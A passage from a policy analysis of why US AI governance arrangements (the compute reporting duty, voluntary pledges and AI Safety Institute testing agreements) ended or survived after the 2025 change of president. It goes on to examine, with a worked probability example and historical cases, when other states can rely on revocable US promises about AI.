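The compulsory reporting duty had the most legal force of these arrangements, but it was the first to end, and it ended in a day. The 2023 pledges, which nobody could enforce, faded without any company publicly withdrawing them. The testing agreements continued on new terms.

At least four things could explain this pattern:

1. legal form, meaning who can end an arrangement and what they have to do to end it;
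2. whether the companies gained from it;
3. whether the government had built up skills and staff that it wanted to keep;
4. whether officials could give it a new purpose, in this case national security instead of safety.

Legal form explains how the reporting duty could end so fast, and the change of purpose best explains which parts of the institute's work continued. The evidence doesn't support much more than that, because the testing agreements had almost every advantage at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones helped them last.

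| | Reporting duty | 2023 pledges | Testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a new president end it by revoking an order? | Yes | No | No, though the commerce secretary could withdraw |
| Did companies gain from it? | Very little | Somewhat | Yes |
| Did it build government skills? | A little | No | Yes |
| Did it have a possible security purpose? | Yes, from the start | In part | Yes |
| What happened? | Ended in a day | Faded | Continued on new terms |

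### What research on executive orders would have predicted

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that 74% had never been revoked.

Their study extends Thrower (2017), *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, which covers revocations between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate what raises or lowers an order's risk of revocation. The theory combines fixed features of an order, such as who controlled Congress when the president signed it, with later changes in the political climate.

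Two of Thrower's predictions have opposite implications for how long Biden's AI order would last. Orders signed under divided government should last longer, because a president facing a hostile Congress tends to write more moderate ones. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 while Republicans controlled the House, so by this prediction it should have been fairly safe. But orders should be less likely to survive once the other party takes the White House, as Republicans did in January 2025.

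Lowande and Poznansky roughly estimate both effects. The average non-ceremonial order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. A successor from the opposing party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points, and signing under unified government raised it by about 3. On these figures alone, Biden's order would probably have survived even a Trump victory.

That bet would have lost partly because the order was unusual in that the Republican platform had promised to repeal it. Trump also revoked 78 orders and memoranda on his first day in 2025, far more than earlier presidents had revoked on arrival. According to *Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript that builds on Thrower's work, Trump revoked 11 of Obama's orders when he took office in 2017, and George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's in his first year.

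The statistics are also less reliable than they look. When Lowande and Poznansky tried to replicate Thrower's results, they found 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. Several effects shrank, disappeared or changed direction depending on the control variables. About 23% of all the revocations come from a single order, which Reagan signed in 1986 to revoke more than 360 mostly obsolete orders. The finding that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with held up best, and it is also the one that fits January 2025.

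Lowande and Poznansky's own theory is that some orders change the world in ways a successor can't easily reverse. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles, from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the revocation had no practical effect, partly because the military had scrapped much of the equipment. A National Guard facility in Michigan had blown up the old vehicles in target practice. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders that directly move or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders.

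The AI reporting duty was among the arrangements that did not last. It produced information only while the government kept demanding it, and a report on one quarter's training runs soon goes out of date.

### What research on agencies would have predicted

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59%, no longer existed by the end of that period. Political scientists used to believe that agencies almost never closed, and an influential 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 had. Kaufman's study left out agencies that had opened and closed between its two survey years, which Lewis corrected for.

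Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated in any given year as those created by executive action, after controlling for factors such as war and unemployment. Lewis says this is because closing a statutory agency takes a new law, and because such an agency can more easily win support from the congressional committees that wrote its law and fund it. An agency's risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation, and roughly doubled under unified government.

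The AI Safety Institute had all of this against it in January 2025. It had no statute, the new president came from the other party, and that party controlled both chambers of Congress. The model multiplies these effects, so the president and unified government together imply:

1.67 × 2 ≈ 3.3 times the risk under a friendly president and a divided government

But the underlying risk of termination is low. Lewis's data contain 251 terminations over 6,477 agency-years, or about 3.9% a year. An agency at three times that rate would still have a 78% chance of lasting two years. On these figures, the institute was likely to survive to the end of 2026, so its survival is weak evidence that it was unusually robust.

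Lewis also defines survival broadly. An agency counts as alive if it only changes its name or moves whole into a larger agency, and as terminated if its name, location and functions all change. By that rule, the institute survived both renamings because it stayed inside NIST. Lewis would probably record a termination if the White House formally took over the institute and gave it a different job, even if the same people kept testing models.

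The comparison isn't exact, since the data stop in 1997 and exclude offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual. The institute might have been one of those offices.

Lewis's follow-up article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), points out that when an agency closes, the government nearly always hands its functions to another one. Reagan's plan to abolish the Department of Education, for instance, would have distributed its work among other agencies. If AI testing is like other government work, it is more likely to last than any particular office that does it. The reporting duty is an exception, because the government simply stopped collecting the reports.

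### How much did legal form matter?

Trump ended the reporting duty by revoking the executive order that imposed it. The pledges and testing agreements rested on consent, so the new administration would have had to decide separately to end the agreements. Of the three arrangements, the reporting duty was the easiest to end because its force came from a presidential order.

Law can still protect an arrangement, but it seems to matter whether a statute requires the activity or only permits it. No statute required the reports or Biden's chip rule, and the new administration dropped both within four months. A 2020 law required guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the administration rewrote that guidance rather than dropping it. Lewis's result about statutory agencies fits this pattern, since a statute that creates an agency normally requires it to exist.

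But legal form can't explain why testing continued. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have closed the institute without asking Congress, but he chose to keep it.

### What was in it for the companies?

Developers got very little in return for reporting to the Commerce Department. The testing agreements, by contrast, gave them free help from people who could draw on classified knowledge, and that help enabled OpenAI to fix a serious flaw in its ChatGPT agent. Companies could normally leave the agreements whenever they liked, so these benefits are the obvious reason to stay.

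Foster (2024) makes a more political version of this argument in *Persistent unilateral action*. Presidents may act alone because the groups that want a policy are too weak to get it through Congress, and the same weakness makes the policy easy to reverse. On this view, executive actions may be short-lived as much because their supporters are weak as because of their legal status. An action can outlast the president who took it if it strengthens those supporters enough to reduce opposition.

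The institute fits this account fairly well. MacKenzie reported that after Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Carson is not a neutral source, since his organization wanted the institute to survive, but OpenAI and Anthropic did keep working with it. No comparable group seems to have campaigned to save the reporting duty. Some companies might have wanted their rivals to have to report, but none had much reason to ask for more paperwork of their own.

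"Gain" can cover almost anything. xAI could presumably have had the same free testing in 2024, but it did not sign an agreement until May 2026, perhaps because it had come to care more about goodwill in Washington. After June 2026, every developer also had reason to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received. If avoiding punishment counts as a gain, any company that cooperates has gained by definition, and no evidence could count against the explanation.

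The explanation is more useful if we count only the benefits of the activity itself, but then it fits the 2023 pledges only loosely. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws costs little and is useful, so it's unsurprising that companies kept doing it. But most of the large developers also kept publishing reports on their models' dangers, even though these reports take work and give critics material.

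### Did the government want to keep its experts?

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians hesitate to close agencies because they cannot undo the closure, and building a replacement is expensive. This argument should apply strongly to AI testing, because few people know how to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, and most of them could earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing. NIST boasted in September 2025 that the institute had assembled a leading group of scientists in machine learning and cybersecurity.

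This explanation is hard to reconcile with the events of February 2025, when the administration came close to dismissing most of the institute's staff simply because they were recent hires. It would hardly have done that if it had been anxious to keep their skills. The reporting duty doesn't fit the explanation well either. The Bureau of Industry and Security still had its experience of running such surveys after the revocation, but it stopped asking about AI.

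The institute's technical skills may have had little to do with its survival in 2025, but they may explain much of its growing role afterward. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that during the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, the institute's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick handled the diplomacy at the G7 summit. It also reports that Thomas Lind, the national cyber director's head of policy, planned to leave, which would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. An administration that suddenly had to judge whether a safeguard worked probably had few other experts to consult.

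### Safety work under a security label

The institute's own list of tasks is the best evidence that purpose mattered, because the other explanations can't easily account for it. The office's legal basis and many of its staff stayed the same, but it kept only the tasks that an official could defend as national security. The June 2025 list still included testing for hacking and biological weapons but dropped work on distinguishing real from synthetic content.

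The change was easy to make. The institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 had already covered hacking and biology, so its staff could do much the same work under a new description. Research on bias in hiring software, for example, would have been much harder to recast.

But the reporting duty had a national-defense purpose from the beginning, and this did not save it. One could reply that nobody had time to defend it on those grounds, since Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, whereas Lutnick announced the institute's new role four and a half months later. That is reasonable, but it implies that a security purpose helps only arrangements that survive a new president's first day.

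It is also unclear whether the new purpose was why officials kept the institute. They may have already wanted to keep the testing and looked for a justification that the new administration could accept. The new purpose would then explain how they saved the institute, but not why they wanted to.

### Did the British institute fare better?

Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute without a statute, in November 2023. It has worked under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, and his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. At the end of November 2026 the institute's directors published an open letter to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) on a website that still describes the institute as a research organization within the science and technology department.

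The UK institute never received the legal powers it was expected to get. It tested 16 models in its first year, when officials still anticipated a statute (MLex, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had praised the UK institute's technical ability but warned that it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). As of October, the Burnham government had not decided how far new rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

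Like its American counterpart, the British institute dropped "safety" from its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris AI summit, where Britain and the United States both refused to sign the joint declaration, according to Computer Weekly. At the same time, the UK government announced a new agreement with Anthropic and said it would seek more with other leading companies. The agreement was mainly about using AI in public services and science, so it gave Anthropic commercial as well as safety reasons to stay on good terms with Britain.

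The institute's access to models held up well for the next year and a half. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. By then it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. It is harder to say how complete this access was. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

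The serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which cites Politico. Access returned after 17 days. No British election or policy change caused the break, and the institute had no legal power to demand access to the models.

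The British case shows that an institute can survive a change of governing party without a statute or a new purpose. The British institute came through the 2024 change of government as a *safety* institute, seven months before Kyle renamed it.

However, the British institute never faced a hostile new government. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models, so if anything it wanted to go further than Sunak. Burnham then inherited the institute from his own party. In January 2025, by contrast, a US president who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy took over an office his predecessor had created.

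The British institute also had a large advantage in skills. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of government computing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that its pre-release tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities, the kind of help that keeps companies interested. Its survival is therefore equally consistent with the explanations based on skills and on benefits to companies, and doesn't show which mattered more.

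A statute might also have protected the British institute less than one would protect the American institute, because a British government with a solid majority can usually repeal a law. Lewis cites work by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems do better to protect a policy by spreading its benefits widely and organizing the people who gain from it. The British institute has done something like this, intentionally or not. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect.

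The 17-day interruption counts against the idea that companies' own interests hold these arrangements together. The developers had as much to gain from British testing in late September as in August, but they apparently stopped sharing new models when their own government asked them to. At least for a few weeks, pressure from Washington outweighed the benefits of testing.

### What one change of president cannot settle

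The three main American cases are too few to separate the four explanations, especially since all three went through the same handover. The testing agreements had willing companies, a skilled team and an obvious security use, and they did not depend on an executive order. It is unclear whether they would have lasted if any one of these four conditions had not held.

Chance probably played a part too. If the staff cuts of February 2025 had gone ahead and the testing agreements had collapsed after the change of president, the same four factors could have been used to explain the collapse. An observer would have said that the institute had no statute, that its companies did not defend it, that its skills were too new to be valued and that the word "safety" had doomed it.

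One safeguard against this kind of storytelling is to say what would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | What would count against it | Any sign of it so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A hostile administration guts an activity that a statute requires, or carefully preserves one that it could end with a signature | Partly: Lutnick kept an institute he was free to close |
| Company benefit | Companies leave testing that still helps them, or stay in testing that no longer does when nobody is pressing them | Partly: the British interruption in September 2026 |
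| Skills and staff | The government readily gives up a skilled team, or testing carries on much as before after the team has gone | Partly: the planned cuts of February 2025 |
| A new purpose | An activity with a clear security use ends anyway, or one without any such use survives a hostile administration | Yes: the reporting duty ended |

None of the four explanations fits every case by itself, but a combination fits better. Legal form determined what Trump could end on his first day. After that, officials had time to choose, and they kept the work that they could justify as national security and that companies were willing to join.

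That account was put together after the events it explains, so it needs to be tested on a new case. The next change of president, due in January 2029, may provide one. If Congress has not acted by then and the new president distrusts government testing of AI models in general, the account implies that the review framework under Trump's June 2026 order will be in more danger than the testing agreements, even though the two cover much the same models.

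## When can a revocable promise be believed by another state?

A foreign government has to decide how far to act on the current US president's promises about AI before it learns whether the next president, who takes office in January 2029, will keep them. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A promise is only useful if the other side relies on it, for instance by closing a program, opening a market or giving up a weapon. After that, the country that made the promise may gain by breaking it, or may have a new leader who never agreed with it. Businesses deal with this by signing contracts that a court can enforce, but no court will hold a president liable for dropping a political commitment to another state.

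Governments rely on such promises anyway, and they are often right to.

### What can take the place of a court

A leader can make a promise believable by doing something that would make no sense if the leader were bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by spending up front, for instance to mobilize troops. Or they can tie their own hands by creating a consequence they will face only if they back down, usually the anger of voters who heard the promise. In Fearon's game model, leaders who use either signal never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands.

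A president could sink costs in an AI promise by spending $200 million on a testing laboratory shared with allies, or tie their own hands by announcing on television that no American model will go on sale untested. But both methods constrain the president who makes the promise. Voters might punish that president for backing down, yet they may well reward a successor who campaigned against the promise from the start.

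Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused signaling with commitment until Fearon separated them. A signal helps other states work out what the current president intends, while a commitment changes what will be worthwhile to do later. A foreign government that worries about the next president needs a commitment, which a sincere speech by the current one does not provide. Sunk costs can help if the money buys something the successor will also want to keep.

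Martin (2000) argues in *Democratic Commitments* that legislatures make international commitments more credible, contrary to the common view that a quarrelsome parliament weakens a country's diplomacy. One reason is that their proceedings are so open that other states can watch the debate, count the opponents and judge how likely a reversal is. If legislators have also voted for the money or the laws that a promise needs, a new leader has to win them over before undoing it. In *The President and International Commitments*, Martin (2003) argues that getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty takes so much time and effort that a president who does it probably intends to comply.

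Sometimes a government means its promise and can't deliver. Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as bargaining at two tables, one with foreigners and one with domestic groups, where any deal has to satisfy both. Putnam calls the domestic stage "ratification", but the term covers more than a vote. If a government agrees on an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund and labor unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the program. Putnam separates voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, where it fails to win the domestic support the deal needs.

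Frontier developers are in much the same position as the unions in that example. A president might sincerely promise Japan that its testers will get early access to every leading American model, but the promise fails if one company refuses and no law compels it to comply. A foreign government can reduce this risk by making its own agreements with developers, as Britain did. But these agreements also depend on the White House, as the 17-day interruption to British testing in September 2026 showed.

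Other states can also punish whoever breaks a promise. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They propose that states punish the leader who cheated rather than the country. Other governments would refuse to cooperate while that leader stayed in office, then start afresh with the successor. Voters would then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and leaders would have a reason not to cheat. McGillivray and Smith (2005), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, extend the analysis to a game that includes noise and lets states cooperate to different degrees.

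This benefits democracies, since an election can repair a country's reputation. The mechanism works less well for AI, because few Americans would change their vote if a president broke a promise about model testing, and a president in a final term does not face the voters again. Foreign governments may also hesitate to withhold cooperation from a country whose models their hospitals and ministries use.

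### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how a government might decide whether to rely on a promise.

Suppose that a state gains B if it relies on a promise and the promise holds, and loses L if it relies on the promise and the promise fails. If it does not rely on the promise, it gains and loses nothing. With a probability p that the promise survives, relying on it is worthwhile on average if:

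p × B > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (L + B)

Now suppose that each presidential election has a 50% chance of changing the party in power. A new party drops an informal arrangement 70% of the time, and a returning party drops it 10% of the time. For a statute, the figures are 15% and 5%. The chances of surviving one election are then:

- informal arrangement: (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.90) = 0.60
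- statute: (0.5 × 0.85) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.90

To survive two elections, an arrangement has to get through both, so the state multiplies each figure by itself.

| | Survives one election | Survives two elections |
|---|---|---|
| Informal arrangement | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Statute | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A country might consider closing its own AI testing program because Washington has promised to test every model. It would save a little money but be in serious trouble if the American testing stopped. If the loss, L, is 4 and the saving, B, is 1, the threshold for the probability that the promise holds is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. The statute meets this threshold over both one and two elections, while the informal arrangement falls short over either.

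A more cautious country keeps its own program and plans its work around the American results. If the promise fails, the country has wasted some effort. With L at 1 and B at 2, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Both arrangements now meet it, although the informal one barely does over two elections.

The same promise can therefore be strong enough for one purpose and too weak for another. The time horizon matters too. Over three elections, the informal arrangement's chance of survival drops to 0.22, too low even for the cautious country, and the statute's drops to 0.73, too low for the country that wants to close its program. A government can also lower its threshold by hedging. If the country that wants to close its program mothballs its laboratory instead of dismantling it, L falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, which the informal arrangement meets over one election.

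The example is too kind to informal arrangements in one way, because it assumes that they can fail only at elections. The events of June 2026 showed how much one administration can change in a month. If the sitting president also has a 10% chance of dropping the arrangement in each year between elections, its chance of lasting a full four-year term and the election that follows is:

0.9⁴ × 0.60 ≈ 0.39

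### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The State Department told Congress that the deal depended on political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

In March 2015, while talks were still going on, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" a deal that Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called the letter propaganda and replied that revocation would violate international law. That September, majorities in both chambers opposed the deal, but its opponents in the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate. Martin's argument about open legislatures fits this case well, since anyone who followed the debate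 could see how weak the deal's support was.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, 38 months after the senators' letter. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran, and Boeing could no longer deliver airliners that Iranian airlines had ordered.

The deal was also fragile for a practical reason. Congress had written many of the sanctions into statutes that let the president waive them for a few months at a time, so a president could break the deal by not renewing the waivers.

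Iran may still have been sensible to sign. It shipped out most of its enriched uranium, but it stored many of its surplus centrifuges under monitoring instead of destroying them, which kept L, in the terms of the worked example, fairly low. It began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019, a little over a year after the American withdrawal.

Iran's response to Joe Biden fits poorly with McGillivray and Smith's theory of leader-specific punishment. Biden took office in 2021 wanting to restore the nuclear deal, and under the theory Iran should have been ready to start afresh with him. Instead, Iranian negotiators demanded a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give. They had evidently concluded that the problem was the American system and that a friendlier president would not fix it.

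### The Paris Agreement

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 was more formal than the Iran deal. It is a treaty under international law, although countries choose their own emissions targets and have no legal duty to meet them. Barack Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 without asking the Senate, on the view that existing law already gave him the authority to do so.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. No country could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The American withdrawal therefore became final on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

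The exit clause kept the United States formally inside the agreement for more than three years after Trump said he would withdraw. It did much less to keep the agreement working in practice, because Trump had also announced that the government would immediately stop carrying out the non-binding parts. During those years, other countries could count on US membership but got very little American climate policy.

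Every change of party in the White House since 2015 has reversed the American position on the Paris Agreement. A country planning investments over 20 years would have been unwise to count on any of those positions lasting. But each country sets its own target under the agreement, so most members lost less from the American withdrawals than they would have if each country's emissions cuts had depended on cuts by the others.

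### Three informal promises that lasted

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces, surface ships and attack submarines, and destroy the ground-based ones, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The United States carried out its withdrawals within about a year, and later presidents of both parties left them in place. It has accused Russia of not fully carrying out the Soviet measures. Congress has since told the navy to field a new nuclear cruise missile by 2034, and putting it on attack submarines would reverse part of Bush's withdrawal.

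The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987, when seven governments agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, but it rests on no treaty and has no power to punish them. The United States carries it out through export regulations, and a 1990 statute requires sanctions on foreign companies that trade improperly in missile technology. The regime has survived, though with looser terms. In 2020 the Trump administration decided on its own to treat many large drones more leniently than the guidelines suggested, and in 2025 it went further by reviewing drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft.

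The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress imposed a nine-month pause on testing that autumn, and President Clinton extended it. He then signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, which the Senate rejected in 1999, but presidents kept to the moratorium anyway. The moratorium has since become less secure. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The moratorium was still in place at the start of 2026.

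Each of these arrangements has gone through six changes of party in the White House. If every informal promise really had a 30% chance of surviving such a change, as in the worked example, the chance of surviving six would be:

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400

At those odds, it would be very unlikely for all three to survive. They are famous partly because they lasted, so we cannot use them to estimate how long a typical informal promise survives. But they do show that informal promises vary too much to have a single survival rate. It is more useful to ask what separates these three from Iran and Paris.

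| Promise | Form | What a president must do to keep it | Can other states see a breach? | American record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | Political commitment | Keep signing sanctions waivers | Yes | Left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement | Treaty joined without a Senate vote | Keep up policies that cut emissions | Yes | Left, rejoined and left again |
| 1991 nuclear initiatives | Parallel announcements | Nothing, once the weapons are gone | Poorly | Largely kept so far |
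| Missile Technology Control Regime | Political understanding, with domestic law behind it | Keep refusing some exports | Partly | Kept, with looser terms |
| Nuclear test moratorium | National policy that began with a statute | Nothing | Yes | Kept until at least early 2026 |

The most obvious difference is support at home. American generals had little use for nuclear artillery by 1991, and weapons scientists learned to maintain warheads without exploding them. But leaving the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement was a popular cause in one of the two parties.

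Inertia also makes some promises easier to believe. A president who wants to resume nuclear testing has to find money, prepare a shaft in Nevada and face objections from local politicians, which could take years. Destroyed warheads are like the police vehicles scrapped under Obama's 2015 order, in that a successor can't restore them just by signing a new order. But inertia weakens promises to test AI models, because the testing ends unless someone keeps hiring testers and companies keep handing over each new model.

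Visibility predicts whether a promise will last less well than one might expect. The 1991 initiatives lasted without inspections, and the Iran deal collapsed despite having some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed. Those inspections covered Iran's conduct, though, and it was the United States that left. Visibility seems to help mainly by giving the other side time to react. Seismic sensors around the world would detect any American nuclear test large enough to matter, so Russia and China can refrain from testing without much fear of falling behind without knowing it. Detection therefore lowers L, even if it does not raise p.

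### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

Anyone choosing cases can find some that support either side, so it is worth looking at larger samples.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares the two instruments the United States uses to make legally binding agreements with other countries. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, while an executive agreement does not. Most executive agreements rest on a statute authorizing agreements of that kind, and a few rest on the president's own powers. International law treats treaties and executive agreements alike. Presidents strongly prefer executive agreements, which are quicker to conclude. The Obama administration concluded 524 of them in its first four years, whereas the Senate approved only 19 treaties during Obama's eight years in office.

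Nyarko studied all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements listed between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off. Nyarko used survival analysis, as Thrower did for executive orders, to estimate each type's risk of ending in a given year. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether the president's opponents controlled Congress. Nyarko argues that winning over the Senate takes political effort, so presidents save treaties for the promises they take most seriously.

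Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that many agreements leave the list because they were always meant to end. For example, the United States signed four successive agreements on farm exports to Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s, each covering different products and quantities. Nyarko's measure counts each expiry as a failure, although the two countries were cooperating throughout.

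Koremenos also argues that an end date can make a promise more believable. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to hold up the price. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. The fast-growing countries would have had a strong reason to break a permanent deal, but a temporary one was worth keeping until the next negotiation. The cooperation continued even as Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983.

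To test the idea more widely, Koremenos used a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably, and far more likely to have an end date. That could explain much of Nyarko's result even if the two kinds of agreement are equally serious. Nyarko's controls for subject do not rule this out, because two agreements on the same subject can be meant to last for quite different lengths of time.

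Koremenos has the stronger argument about what the data can show, because a study of broken promises would need to count only the agreements that ended early. But an agreement's legal form may still matter, since a president may take more care over a promise that had to pass the Senate. Neither data set includes political commitments like the Iran deal, because both contain only agreements that are binding under international law. If AI promises to other states are weaker than anything in either sample, Nyarko's findings give no reason for confidence in them, and Koremenos's defense of short agreements applies to them only by analogy.

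### Do democracies keep their promises when the government changes?

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) comes closer to measuring broken promises. It examines bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 for cases where a country ended an alliance before its scheduled end date. The arrival of a new leader who drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader was associated with more early exits in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

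This is encouraging for anyone relying on the United States, but military alliances are an unusually favorable case. Governments usually write them down with some care, legislatures often approve them, and soldiers on both sides build careers around them.

In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) also cover economic sanctions, votes in the United Nations General Assembly and trade. They found that democracies' foreign policies were at least as stable as those of non-democracies, and often more stable. The exception was trade, where a new leader with different supporters tended to bring change in democracies too.

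Mattes gives two reasons for the general pattern in an interview about the book, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023). A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, so successive leaders usually share many supporters and want similar things. A leader who wants a change may also face resistance from the legislature, the courts or the bureaucracy. Trump criticized NATO constantly in his first term but did not withdraw the United States from it, and Mattes partly credits the members of Congress who voted overwhelmingly to support the alliance.

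The results on United Nations votes are especially relevant to informal promises because, as Mattes points out, the executive alone decides how a country votes there and no treaty dictates the choice. Democracies still voted fairly consistently. But few voters know or care about General Assembly votes, while trade creates obvious winners and losers at home. AI policy looks more like trade in this respect. It affects some of the richest US companies, and the two parties had already taken opposite positions on Biden's AI order by the 2024 election.

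Both researchers also worry that the past may be a poor guide. Mattes describes polarization in which policy becomes "undoing what the other side has done", regardless of anyone's interests. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, Leeds suggested that Brexit and Trump's first-term reversals might be exceptions. That was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to see American reversals as exceptions now that Trump has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement a second time.

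### Is informality the real weakness?

On one view, these promises are unreliable because they are informal. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that regular changes of government and the influence of organized interest groups can make a democracy's informal commitments problematic. They conclude that democracies have the most to gain from formal commitments. A president's personal assurance is good for eight years at most, so it is worth less than that of a dictator who expects to rule for 30.

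The Iran deal fits this view closely. Its opponents announced that they would use its informality to undo it, and one of them later did. Supporters of formality can add that shared interests sustain a promise only while they last, and that a state most needs protection once they end. A statute still gives some protection then, as the codified sanctions on Russia did when Trump wanted to lift them in his first term.

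This argument is convincing about statutes but much less so about treaties. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left two more arms-control treaties in 2019 and 2020. The Senate had approved all three, and neither president asked its permission to leave. When members of Congress sued Jimmy Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he needed Congress's consent. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had also approved. Congress can restrict this power by statute, and in 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A treaty may therefore protect a foreign state less than an ordinary domestic law does.

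The opposing view is that states keep promises, whatever their form, when the promises suit them and others can check them. The 1991 initiatives and the test moratorium have outlasted several Senate-approved treaties. Koremenos adds that formality can be a bad sign, since countries may accept a permanent treaty because it is too vague to require much of them. The coffee agreements expired, but they demanded far more of the United States than many human rights treaties that remain in force.

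Research on AI agreements tends to support the same conclusion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty among NATO members and China that would cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke assumes that no signatory could physically stop another's training, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, even with a formal treaty.

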